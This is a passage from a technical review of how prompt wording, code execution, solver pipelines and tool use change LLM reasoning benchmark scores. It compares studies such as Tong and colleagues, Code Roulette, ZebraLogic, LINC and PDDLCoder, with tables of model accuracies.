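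A small constant error rate does not fit the pattern either. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, a list of T tokens is entirely right with probability p to the power T. With p = 0.9999, that gives 97% for five disks and 77% for eight. With p = 0.999, it gives 73% and 8%. Neither value produces the observed pattern of nearly perfect accuracy at five disks and close to zero at eight.

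Lawsen asked four models for a Lua function that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no percentage or number of trials, and he notes that his budget did not allow enough trials for a strong statistical sample. He also describes testing the same models as Shojaee and colleagues, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both studies. Choosing 15 disks adds no difficulty, because the same short recursive function works for any number of disks. The test supports the claim that models can write a textbook program, but it doesn't address whether they can carry one out, which Shojaee and colleagues tested by supplying the algorithm.

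Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. Instances with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so a model scored zero on them whatever it wrote. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

Asking for a program instead of a list of moves is a much bigger change than rewording, because the model only has to write the program and a computer runs it. Lawsen is right that the two requests test different abilities. The 68% error rate on working programs is much better evidence for that than the Lua test. *LEAD* (2026) separates the abilities within plain language. It gives the model the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and makes it write each move and the resulting position, which distinguishes a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly.

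### Does a program carry the same information as prose?

To explain why simulated code did no better than prose, Tong and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model. They divide the model's working into a core B, which contains everything that determines the answer, and a surface U, which doesn't affect it. For the calendar item, B would hold the busy periods, the half-hour length and Frank's preference. U would hold variable names in a program, or turns of phrase in prose. The surface of prose equals the surface of code plus some extra variation:

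U(prose) = U(code) + η.

The right answer is a linear function of the core plus noise, θ·B + ε. The model also assumes that the surface of code averages zero for any core, that the extra variation η averages zero for any core and code surface, and that the noise ε averages zero for any values of the others.

Now take any predictor that adds up the core and the surface with fixed weights, a·B + v·U. Because the surface is unrelated to both the core and the noise, its average squared error splits into a part that depends only on a and a part that equals the average of (v·U)². For prose, this second part is the average of (v·U(code))² plus the average of (v·η)², since the cross-term averages out to zero. So

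error with prose − error with code = average of (v·η)²,

which is never negative. A predictor that ignores the surface has v = 0 and does equally well with either.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions that prose and code share the same core and that nothing in the extra prose helps to find the answer, which are most of what one would want to prove. Real models are also not linear, and the benchmark counts right and wrong answers instead of squared errors. Tong and colleagues list several of these limits, including that code may leave out information the answer depends on. The shared core is the important assumption for prompt wording. If a rewording leads a model to drop Frank's preference from its program but keep it in its prose, B differs between the two routes and the theorem doesn't apply.

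They tested the idea by having a model translate its programs back into prose. A model then answered each question in one of three ways: alone, with the original plain-language reasoning attached, or with the translated reasoning attached. If code keeps everything that matters, translated reasoning should help as much as the original. Over three models and 1,000 problems per model, the difference between the two kinds of reasoning was not statistically significant. A more detailed run with Claude Haiku 4.5 varied the number of exemplars in the translation prompt:

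| Exemplars in the translation prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with original prose, % | 55.70 | 55.70 | 55.70 | 55.70 | 55.70 | 55.70 | 56.50 |
| Question with translated prose, % | 42.41 | 45.78 | 49.58 | 48.52 | 49.37 | 50.00 | 52.00 |
| Gap, points | −13.29 | −9.92 | −6.12 | −7.17 | −6.33 | −5.70 | −4.50 |

The question alone scored 32.70%, or 39.00% in the ten-exemplar run, which used a different sample of problems. Translated prose scored higher than the question alone every time, but lower than the original. This shortfall could arise because the programs leave out something useful or because the translations do. The gap narrows with more exemplars, which suggests that part of it comes from poor translation. Either way, a non-significant difference does not show that the two are equivalent.

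In the same table, adding five examples to the translator's prompt raised accuracy by 7.6 points, about 50 times the average difference between plain-language reasoning and simulated code.

### One template per route

Tong and colleagues wrote one template for each route and report no rewordings, so the study doesn't measure how scores vary with wording for any pair of models. Their intervals come from resampling the problems, so they indicate how much the gaps would change with different problems, but not with different wording. This hardly matters for the 31-point gap. Both routes use the same program, so rewording the request for it would close the gap only if it hurt one route far more than the other. Rewording could more easily change the 0.15-point gap, because it compares responses to two different instructions.

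In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replacing a general request for step-by-step reasoning with a request for specific kinds of reasoning raised one Granite model's accuracy on one group of planning tasks by 7.2 points and lowered a larger Granite model's by 2.3. That is a bigger change to the prompt than a rewording. By comparison, switching between plain language and simulated code changed the scores of the six models in Tong and colleagues' main test by at most 1.2 points.

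| Model | Plain language, % | Simulated code, % | Executed code, % | Simulated minus plain | Executed minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 | +0.3 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 | −0.1 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 | +0.7 | 33.7 |
| Codestral-2508 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 | +0.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 | −1.2 | 36.1 |
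| Mixtral-8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 | +0.5 | 28.9 |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Asking for simulated code helped four models slightly and hurt two. GPT-4o-mini's loss (p = 0.007) would remain significant after correcting for testing six models, but Codestral's gain (p = 0.028) would not. The average of +0.15 therefore combines small effects in opposite directions. With only one template per route, the results can't show whether GPT-4o-mini is worse at working through code or reacts badly to that particular instruction.

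All six models gained from execution, by 23.5 to 36.9 points, and their ranking changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first in plain language but fifth with executed code, while Codestral, a model specialised in programming, rises from fourth to first. Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is 0.2, so a model's rank in plain language is a poor predictor of its rank with code. Part of Haiku's drop comes from slow programs, as 32% of its classified failures were timeouts, compared with 9% across all six models. The six models are some way behind the current frontier, but execution also scored higher in a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although the routes in that test had unequal numbers of counted answers.

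The gain depends even more on the type of task than on the model. On the six NP-hard tasks, which are optimization problems with no known fast exact method, executing the code instead of having the model simulate it added 53.0 points. It added 39.0 on the three arithmetic tasks and only 2.5 on four tasks of selection and string matching. The NP-hard tasks make up about a third of the problems and account for more than half of the overall gap. Their gain may be so large because the Python environment included PuLP, a library that passes optimization problems to a solver. A model simulating a program that calls PuLP cannot realistically trace the solver's search in text. Part of the benefit that Tong and colleagues attribute to running code may therefore come from the solver.

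Ten of the 40 tasks are in groups where all three routes scored 0%. Five are scheduling, sorting and geometry tasks with 68 problems, four are slower dynamic-programming and shortest-path tasks with 37, and one is a graph task with a single problem. Execution alone accounts for 1,908 attempts at these problems, none of them correct. Bad programming is an unlikely explanation, since all six models can sort a list with one built-in Python command. A more likely explanation is that the answer key follows a convention that the prompt doesn't state. For example, it might list the positions of the sorted elements where a model returns the elements themselves. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and an error in the marking software would produce the same pattern.

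If the zeros do come from an unstated convention, they make code look slightly less useful than it is. Without those ten tasks, executed code would score 54.0% instead of 48.8%, and its lead over simulation would grow from 31.5 to 34.8 points. The zeros would also reflect a wording problem that no interpreter can fix, because the prompt never stated the convention.

### Rewording the request for a program

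Three studies from 2026 reword prompts for code directly. They disagree about how much the wording matters, partly because some change the description of the problem and others change the instructions around it.

In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) altered problem descriptions by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the text. They gave the altered descriptions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared the resulting programs with those written from the original description. They measured similarity with TSED, which compares the nested structure of two programs and runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Similarity fell to about 0.3 when typos had changed 60% of the characters, which leaves the text hardly readable. Synonyms lowered similarity less, with a drop when the first 10% of words were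 replaced and a slow decline after that. Even at the highest replacement rates, Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed above 0.6, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku ended just below 0.5.

Paleyes and colleagues also ran each unaltered prompt five times at temperature 0, a control that CombEval's rewrite test lacked. On 22 open-ended tasks they wrote themselves, programs from the same prompt had a similarity of 0.7, and changing 10% of the text brought it below 0.5. Much of the difference between programs on those tasks would therefore occur without any rewording. Sensitivity was lowest on 20 old problems from the programming site LeetCode, which the models had probably seen in training, and higher on 20 problems posted after their training data ended, so a benchmark of well-known problems will tend to understate the effect of wording.

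Paleyes and colleagues deliberately do not measure correctness, and structural similarity does not reliably indicate it. If a model replaced the loop in the calendar program with a single expression, similarity would fall even though the program still printed 9:00. If it typed 680 instead of 690 in Emily's schedule, the structure would stay the same but the schedule would be wrong. *Code Roulette* is good evidence that rewording leads models to write different programs, but the share of those programs that are wrong is still unknown.

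Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, ran the programs against unit tests, which check a program's output on known cases. They used 210 hard Python problems from the MHPP benchmark and 298 from BigCodeBench, and altered the descriptions in seven ways, including flipping letter case, swapping letters, substituting synonyms, and translating the text into another language and back. They asked for the program either on its own or after pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps.

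In one of their examples, changing only the capitalization of a task description led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write a program that takes a different approach. The task is to put jobs in the order in which a machine should do them, given each job's start time and length. From the original description, the model wrote a program that sorts the jobs by length and ignores the start times. From the same description with irregular capital letters, it wrote one that steps through time and considers only the jobs that have already started. The second approach is closer to the task, but the code as printed never removes a finished job from the list, so it would run forever. Neither program would have solved the task when run.

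On average, the alterations changed the pass rate by 6% to 22% of its original value. Which alteration had the largest effect depended on what the models were asked to write. Changing word endings, such as "returns" to "returned", changed the rate by 10% when models wrote only code and by 22% when they wrote pseudocode first. Translation into another language and back changed it by 10% and 6%, respectively. These averages ignore direction, so improvements count as much as losses. They also exaggerate changes in low scores. DeepSeek-Coder solved 22 BigCodeBench tasks (7.4%) at the first attempt, so gaining or losing two tasks counts as a 9% change. Some changes of that size would occur without any rewording, because the researchers sampled answers at temperatures 0.5 and 1.0.

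Liu and colleagues also changed only the instructions, adding a warning that the description might contain typos or synonyms and telling the model to infer the intended behaviour. On clean descriptions, where the warning didn't apply, Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate rose from 26.2% to 32.4% (from 55 of the 210 tasks to 68). With pseudocode it rose from 27.6% to 31.0%. Pseudocode therefore went from helping by three tasks under the short instructions to hurting by three under the longer ones, though differences that small could easily be chance. With ten attempts per task, the longer instructions also reduced pseudocode's advantage, from 7.6 points to 1.9.

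The effect of pseudocode also varied by model. Pseudocode cut CodeLlama-13B's pass rate on the hard Python problems from 17.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5 mini's from 55.2% to 49.0%, but raised DeepSeek-Coder's on BigCodeBench from 7.4% to 10.4%. A paired test over all the conditions gave p = 0.705, which is no evidence of an overall difference. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reject the hypothesis of no difference because the effects vary so much between models and benchmarks. The variation deserves attention, but their overall test doesn't support rejecting the hypothesis.

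Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, found much less sensitivity. The models they tested read a description of a mechanical system, such as a pendulum or a slider-crank, and write Python code that simulates it. Each model first chooses the simulation components it needs from a list, and the software supplies their documentation. A computer runs the code and compares the result with an expert's simulation. The researchers tried six templates for choosing components and four for writing code, ranging from minimal guidance to explicit instructions. They describe the changes in score as moderate and call the pipeline insensitive to prompt formulation.

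That conclusion is hard to check, because the scores for each template appear only in bar charts, without ranges. It may also be too strong for comparing models. Without a separate reasoning phase, the three best open models scored 82.1%, 81.1% and 81.1% on 1,000 tasks each, so even a moderate change could reorder them. Turning on the reasoning phase did reorder them, raising Gemma 4 31B from 81.1% to 86.0% and lowering Qwen 3.6 27B from 82.1% to 77.9%.

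Gerstmayr and colleagues varied only the instructions and kept the descriptions of the mechanical systems fixed. They had already revised those descriptions several times to make them clear, and in doing so found that the best commercial model exposed about as many human errors in the task definitions and reference programs as it made itself. For the eight best open models, 9.9% of the simulations did not run successfully. Another 17.1% ran but failed a later check, often because the model had set a detail such as a mass or joint position incorrectly. Models take those details from the descriptions, which the researchers did not vary.

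## Solver pipelines: sensitivity moves to the translation step

With code execution, the model no longer has to do the arithmetic, and this accounted for nearly all of the benefit in tests by Tong and colleagues. A solver pipeline also handles the search. The model still has to translate the problem's text into formulas, and that is where wording can now cause errors.

### From text to formulas to an answer

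*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, which suit solvers well. Hugging Face's earlier introduction to the benchmark, also called *ZebraLogic* (2024), includes one of the smallest puzzles. Two houses stand in a row, numbered 1 and 2 from left to right. Arnold lives in one and Eric in the other. One of them owns a Ford F-150 and the other a Tesla Model 3, and one keeps a cat and the other a horse. The two clues are that Eric is directly left of the person who owns the Tesla, and that the person who keeps horses is in the first house.

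To formalize the puzzle, the model gives each name, car and animal a variable whose value is a house number:

```
Eric, Arnold, ford, tesla, cat, horse: each 1 or 2
Eric ≠ Arnold     ford ≠ tesla     cat ≠ horse
Eric = tesla − 1       (first clue)
horse = 1              (second clue)
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy every line. Six variables with two values each allow 64 assignments. The three inequalities leave 8, the first clue leaves 2 and the second leaves 1. Eric lives in house 1 with the Ford and the horse, and Arnold lives in house 2 with the Tesla and the cat.

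The translation can fail in several ways, including by omitting a constraint. No clue says that the cat and the horse live in different houses, so the model has to infer this from the general statement that each house has a unique attribute of each kind. If it leaves out cat ≠ horse, two assignments fit the remaining formulas, and one of them puts both animals in house 1. He and Wang's exemplar program for these puzzles requests only one solution from the solver, so a program modelled on it would print one of the two without any warning.

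A mistake can also go unnoticed because the puzzle is small. If the model translates "directly left of" as Eric < tesla, it still gets the right answer if the puzzle has only two houses. With three, the same formula would also let Eric live in house 1 and the Tesla's owner in house 3.

Sometimes the missing rule is common knowledge. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) gives the premise "People like Mark love bbq" and asks whether Mark is not human. A person answers immediately, but a solver can't, because no formula encodes the fact that Mark is human.

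Inconsistent names can also break a translation. The puzzle lists the animal as "horse", but the second clue mentions "horses", and a model that copies the text too closely might use both. Lam and colleagues warn that writing "Jompuses" for "Jompus" will make a solver report an error, but that probably depends on the solver. Z3 requires the program to declare its names first, so an undeclared name stops it. Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic (the standard formal language of properties, relations, "all" and "some"), accepts new names and treats two spellings as two unrelated properties. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) describes translations that contain both "Dog" and "CuteDog". Without a formula that makes every cute dog a dog, Prover9 can't complete the proof, and the pipeline answers "Uncertain".

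Better models still make this kind of mistake. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) tested solver pipelines built on GPT-5 and three other strong models from 2025, and found that most errors came from defining the same predicate twice.

Syntax errors are easier to detect because the solver rejects the input. When Lam and colleagues reran an earlier pipeline called SatLM, the share of its programs that ran fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket. They attribute this to changes in the model. Bansal and colleagues generated 2,040 translations with one pipeline, and Prover9 could not process 341 of them. Typical errors were missing parentheses and relations that took two arguments in one formula and one in another.

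Some formal languages also lack a construct that the text needs. Pyke, a rule-based solver, has no built-in "either A or B but not both", so Lam and colleagues could not use it on FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by experts. The reading of "or" can change the answer. In one example problem from Bansal and colleagues, all paper is woodware, all woodware is dispensable, all dispensable things are environment-friendly, and a worksheet is either paper or environment-friendly. If "either" rules out being both, the worksheet can't be paper, because all paper is environment-friendly. If "either" allows both, the worksheet may or may not be paper. Asked whether the worksheet is paper, a solver would answer "no" or "unknown" depending on the formula it received, and each answer would be correct for that formula.

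A solver's guarantee covers only the step from formulas to answer. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) therefore splits a pipeline's accuracy into two factors. The execution rate p is the share of translations that the solver accepts, and the execution accuracy a is the share of those that give the right answer. If failed translations count as wrong, accuracy is p·a. Some testers guess at random when a translation fails, which adds (1 − p)·c to accuracy, where c is the chance of guessing correctly.

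### Distracting sentences and inserted negations

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave seven models 520 yes/no questions from LogicBench, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a short text. They kept the instructions fixed and made two kinds of change to the text, producing seven altered datasets. The first added irrelevant sentences at the beginning. These were facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies such as "True is not false". The second inserted a negation into a premise, so that it contradicted common knowledge and reversed the right answer. Both changes test whether a pipeline follows the text it receives, though neither is strictly a rewording.

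The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or translated the text into first-order logic for a theorem prover. When the translation didn't parse, the software picked "yes" or "no" at random. Without added sentences, formalization did about as well as plain-language reasoning. When sentences were added, average accuracy in plain language stayed at 73% to 74%, while formalization lost between 4 and 11 points. The table shows the results for six models with added logical statements, one of the two kinds of added sentences that hurt formalization most.

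| Model | Step by step in plain language, % | Formalization, % | Translations that ran, % | Right answers among those that ran, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 73 | 52 | 4 | 70 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 64 | 61 | 37 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 54 | 23 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 63 | 47 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 71 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 73 | 74 | 80 |

The formalization score follows from the last two columns. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71. The score is low mainly because 30% of the answers are random guesses, made when the translation fails. Hoppe and colleagues suggest using plain-language reasoning as a backup in those cases. If plain-language reasoning were as accurate on those items as on the rest, the combined score would be 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.76 = 0.79, which is higher than either method alone.

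Inserted negations hurt every method, lowering average accuracy by 12 to 13 points. They did not cause more syntax errors in the solver pipeline, so the translations that ran must have been wrong more often. Hoppe and colleagues infer that the models mistranslated the inserted "not".

Part of this drop may come from a difference in the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. In the original set, 340 of the 520 correct answers are "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 65%. The set with negations has 160 questions split evenly between "yes" and "no", so the same model would score 50%. A model with any bias towards "no" would lose accuracy from this change alone. The comparison between methods is safer because all methods faced the same questions on each dataset.

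Sending error messages back to the model fixed syntax errors but did not improve the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B on texts with Wikipedia sentences, specific error messages raised the share of translations that ran from 78% to 97%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 70%. The repaired formulas therefore did no better than the random guesses they replaced. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues also found that more translations ran but accuracy fell.

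Wang and colleagues tested newer models and found the opposite result for distractions. As they added irrelevant rules and facts, the solver pipeline's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.7%, while that of plain-language reasoning fell from 83.0% to 77.0%. The most likely reason for the different results is that weak models' translations often fail to run, and distractions then lower accuracy a great deal. Wang and colleagues also generated their problems from formulas and discarded any where a model's reading of the text disagreed with the solver's answer. This filter removes badly phrased problems but may also remove some that are merely hard to translate.

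On standard benchmarks, the solver now adds almost nothing for strong models. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, Wang and colleagues measured an average pipeline advantage between −0.25 and +0.63 points, with most scores above 98%. The paper on an earlier pipeline, Logic-LM, reported gains of about 12 points with GPT-4 on two of the same benchmarks.

The advantage returns on longer problems, at about 5 points when the answer takes 6 to 9 steps, 8 points at 10 to 13 and 14 points at 14 to 17. The solver pipeline also gets worse with length, because the model has more formulas to write and more names to keep consistent. The prompts were not fully matched, as the solver pipeline received three worked examples and plain-language reasoning received none.

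### Steadier but less accurate

Bansal and colleagues tested whether a solver makes a pipeline less sensitive to surface changes. They used LINC, a 2023 pipeline in which a model translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic and Prover9 decides between "True", "False" and "Uncertain". Their 81 problems came from FOLIO in two versions. For the second version, earlier researchers had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic, so the right answer stayed the same. In Hoppe and colleagues' counterfactuals, by contrast, an inserted negation reversed the answer. Every method took a majority vote over ten answers per problem.

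| Model | Step by step, original nouns, % | Step by step, swapped nouns, % | LINC, original nouns, % | LINC, swapped nouns, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 72.8 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9 | 90.1 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

Swapping nouns changed LINC's accuracy by at most four problems out of 81 for any model, while step-by-step reasoning solved 21 fewer problems with Mistral and 16 fewer with Llama. Step-by-step reasoning still scored higher than LINC on the swapped problems for all five models, by 5 to 23 points. On these problems, LINC scored higher than answering without reasoning for three of the models.

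LINC may also be stable partly because it tends to answer "Uncertain", which it does when mismatched names break a proof. Qwen2.5 7B on its own tended to make the opposite error, answering "True" or "False" too often when the premises didn't settle the question. Where a confident wrong answer does more harm than an "Uncertain", that difference could justify some loss of accuracy.

LINC's stability does help with comparing models. If we treat the two versions of the problems as two wordings, the largest wording spread for any pair of models is 27.2 points with step-by-step reasoning and 8.6 points with LINC. Under step-by-step reasoning, Llama leads Qwen2.5 7B by 4.9 points with the original nouns and trails it by 13.6 with the swapped ones. Under LINC, Llama trails in both versions. But LINC mostly measures how well a model writes formulas, so its steadier ranking compares models on a narrower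 skill.

The gap in accuracy depends partly on the worked examples in the prompt. Bansal and colleagues added a sentence of explanation between each premise and its formula in these examples, and told the model to do the same. On the 204 problems of the FOLIO validation set, this raised LINC's accuracy for all five models, by 1.0 to 9.8 points, but LINC still scored below step-by-step reasoning for each model. On the 81 problems with their original nouns, the change lowered LINC's accuracy for three of the five. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because of how the earlier researchers selected those problems, but with so few problems, chance could also explain part of it.

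### The formal language as part of the template

A prompt that asks for formulas has to name a formal language, and it usually includes an example in that language. The choice of language can change a score far more than ordinary rewording does. Lam and colleagues gave four models the same problems with one worked example, changing only the formal language to suit Z3, Prover9 or Pyke. ProofWriter is a set of deduction problems in simple English, and the table shows accuracy on the part of it that allows "Unknown" as an answer.

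| Model | Z3, % | Prover9, % | Pyke, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 |

GPT-4o ranks last of the four models with Z3 and first with Prover9 and Pyke. The Spearman correlation between the Z3 and Prover9 rankings is −0.8. Gemini 1.0 Pro leads GPT-4o by 16.8 points with Z3 and trails it by 42.5 with Pyke, a 59-point swing. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how much the choice of solver can affect a comparison.

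The share of translations that run and the share of those that give the right answer show where each model fails. With Z3, only 75% of GPT-4o's translations ran, but 99% of those gave the right answer. With Prover9, 87% of Gemini's translations ran, but only 72% of those were right. GPT-4o had trouble with Z3's syntax, whereas Gemini wrote formulas that Prover9 accepted but that often misstated the problem.

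These comparisons change the solver together with the language. Beiser and colleagues partly separate the two, because two of their four languages go to the same solver, Prover9. One is textbook first-order logic with its mathematical symbols. The other is the notation of NLTK, a Python library for language processing. Their software converts the textbook version into NLTK notation before calling Prover9. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 33.2% accuracy on two benchmarks with the textbook notation and 15.8% with NLTK. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 76.5% with the textbook notation and 84.1% with NLTK.

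The other two languages, Pyke and answer set programming (a rule-based language for search problems), bring larger changes. GPT-4o-mini leads Ministral-8B by 26.0 points with answer set programming and by 19.8 with Pyke, but trails it by 2.5 with NLTK and by 3.1 with textbook logic. First-order logic had the highest average over the seven models, at 65%, and Pyke the lowest, at about 46%. An earlier paper, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), compared Pyke with answer set programming, with varying amounts of extra information in the prompt, and found gaps of up to 53.2 points between set-ups. Beiser and Penz argue that the names in an example also matter, because Rains → WetStreet gives a model more information than p1 → p2.

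Some of these gaps come from a length limit. Most models could write at most 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length before answering. Raising DeepSeek-R1's limit to 20,480 tokens increased its accuracy with NLTK from 20.9% to 80.3%. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is also a reasoning model but ran only with the shorter limit, so some of its low scores may come from unfinished answers.

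Beiser and colleagues also tried eight prompting styles for each language, which differed in details such as whether the example was in markdown. For DeepSeek-V3 with textbook logic, the standard error over 16 scores (eight styles on two benchmarks) was 6.57 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 26 points. Part of that spread comes from the difference between the two benchmarks, but the average score was 76.5% and the best was 100%, so anyone who tried only one style could have reported a very different number.

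Notation also mattered when Hoppe and colleagues compared three ways of writing first-order logic that carry the same information. On texts with Wikipedia sentences, GPT-4o-mini led Llama 3.1 70B by 82% to 73% in the usual notation. In TPTP, a notation designed for theorem provers, Llama led by 84% to 82%.

### What one exemplar can add

The largest measured effect of adding an example to the prompt comes from He and Wang's tests of GPT-4o on 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles. They asked for a program in Python with a constraint library or in Prolog, a logic programming language. The prompt contained either no example or one puzzle with its declarative translation.

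| Route for GPT-4o | Easy puzzles, % | Hard puzzles, % | All puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 77.9 | 8.9 | 28.2 |
| Prolog, no exemplar | 64.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 |
| Prolog, one exemplar | 96.8 | 44.0 | 58.8 |
| Python, no exemplar | 69.7 | 26.5 | 38.1 |
| Python, one exemplar | 96.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 |

The pipeline advantage for this model on this benchmark is 0.7 or 43.5 points, depending on the prompt. On easy puzzles, the advantage is negative without an exemplar and positive with one.

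The plain-language row almost certainly comes from the public leaderboard. He and Wang mark these figures with an asterisk and say they calculated accuracy by puzzle size from results in the benchmark's repository. Their marked scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.4% overall and 12.4% on hard puzzles, match those Hugging Face published in 2024. The leaderboard's prompt has its own worked example with reasoning steps and requires the answer in JSON.

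The plain-language and code scores come from tests with different prompts, output formats and testers, and the code tests also allowed retries after syntax errors. These differences probably can't explain a 43.5-point advantage, but they could easily explain a 0.7-point one and perhaps the 9.9-point advantage with Python and no exemplar.

Without an exemplar, GPT-4o tended to write imperative programs that skipped steps of the reasoning. An exemplar led it to translate the puzzles clue by clue instead. On 160 mid-sized puzzles, the exemplar raised accuracy with Prolog from 43% to 83%, while allowing up to ten attempts instead of one did not improve it. Most of the programs written without an exemplar ran, so their errors were in how they represented the puzzles.

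The exemplar may also help because it shows the model finished translations of phrases that recur throughout the test. ZebraLogic's software builds clues from a small set of sentence patterns, and Hugging Face lists seven groups of them. The exemplar's five clues cover three of these groups: two things in the same house, two neighbouring houses, and one house directly left of another. The gain might be smaller on puzzles with clues that people wrote freely.

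A solver can also run out of time, and changing the prompt does not fix that. With Prolog and an exemplar, GPT-4o scored 0% on all eight puzzle sizes with more than about 190 million possible arrangements, and at least 65% on all seventeen sizes with fewer than 8 million. This sharp drop looks more like programs failing to finish their search than GPT-4o mistranslating the clues. Without those eight sizes, the Prolog average would be 86.5% instead of 58.8%.

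He and Wang found that the benefit of code also depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 94.6% in plain language and 87.7% with Python and no exemplar. CodeLlama-13B scored 22.1% in plain language and 38.9% with Python and an exemplar. GPT-4o's programs sometimes missed rules that the problem left unstated, and this lost more points than the interpreter gained on simple sums. On a version with much larger numbers, code raised GPT-4o's score from 69.1% to as much as 78.0%. CodeLlama is from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes in text, so these results are not a good guide to how much code would help them.

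### Planning problems

Tests of planning use newer models and give the translator less help. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes planning tasks in ordinary language and withholds the conditions and effects of each action, so the model must infer them and write them in PDDL. A planner then finds a plan, and a simulator checks whether it works. On 106 problems, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% when it planned directly, step by step. Two earlier PDDL pipelines lowered its score to 45.3% and 34.9%, while PDDLCoder, in which the model chooses its own sequence of checks and repairs, raised it to 89.6%. Depending on the pipeline, the model scored between 39.6 points lower and 15.1 points higher than it did by planning directly.

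The number of problems solved also varies widely between models. With PDDLCoder, Gemma 4 31B solved 65 of the 106 problems and Qwen 3.6 35B solved 11. Llama 4 Scout solved none, mostly because it rarely wrote valid PDDL. The ranking of the earlier methods also changed from model to model. Laule and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences mean little.

In one of their tasks, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and the description never says that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another one. If a model leaves this rule out of its translation, the planner still finds a plan, but the plan fails in the simulator. PDDLCoder guards against this with a separate model call that compares the plan with the original description. When Laule and colleagues removed that check, success on the ring task fell from 93.3% to 40.0%. On the Tower of Hanoi it rose from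 75% to 85%, a difference of two problems.

The wording of the problems may favour DeepSeek v4 Flash, the model that scored highest. Laule and colleagues wrote the description of each task and two or three sample problems by hand, then had DeepSeek v4 Flash write the remaining problems. Its own phrasing may be easier for it to translate, and they did not test the models on the same problems in anyone else's words.

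## Tool loops: when the wording decides whether the model calls the program

When a tester requires a program for every item, rewording the prompt can lead the model to write a worse program, but there will still be one to run. In a tool loop, rewording can lead the model to skip the program altogether, and then even a tool that never makes a mistake doesn't help on that item.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski illustrate this with a chemistry question that asks for the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) in a molecule. The question gives the molecule as C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br, a standard way to write a structure as a line of text. The molecule has ten heavy atoms, eight carbons and two bromines, and one of the available tools returns that count. Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before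 the question, it counted atoms in prose until it reached its length limit, and its answer was wrong. When the researchers included the tool's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

### Matched conditions

Adding tools lengthens the prompt, requires the model to learn a call syntax, makes it write more text before answering, and gives it new information, all at the same time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore ran the same items and the same five wordings under several conditions that differ in only some of these respects. Six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters answered questions in five domains: molecules (504 items), graphs (504), written music (361), financial tables (500) and mathematics (336).

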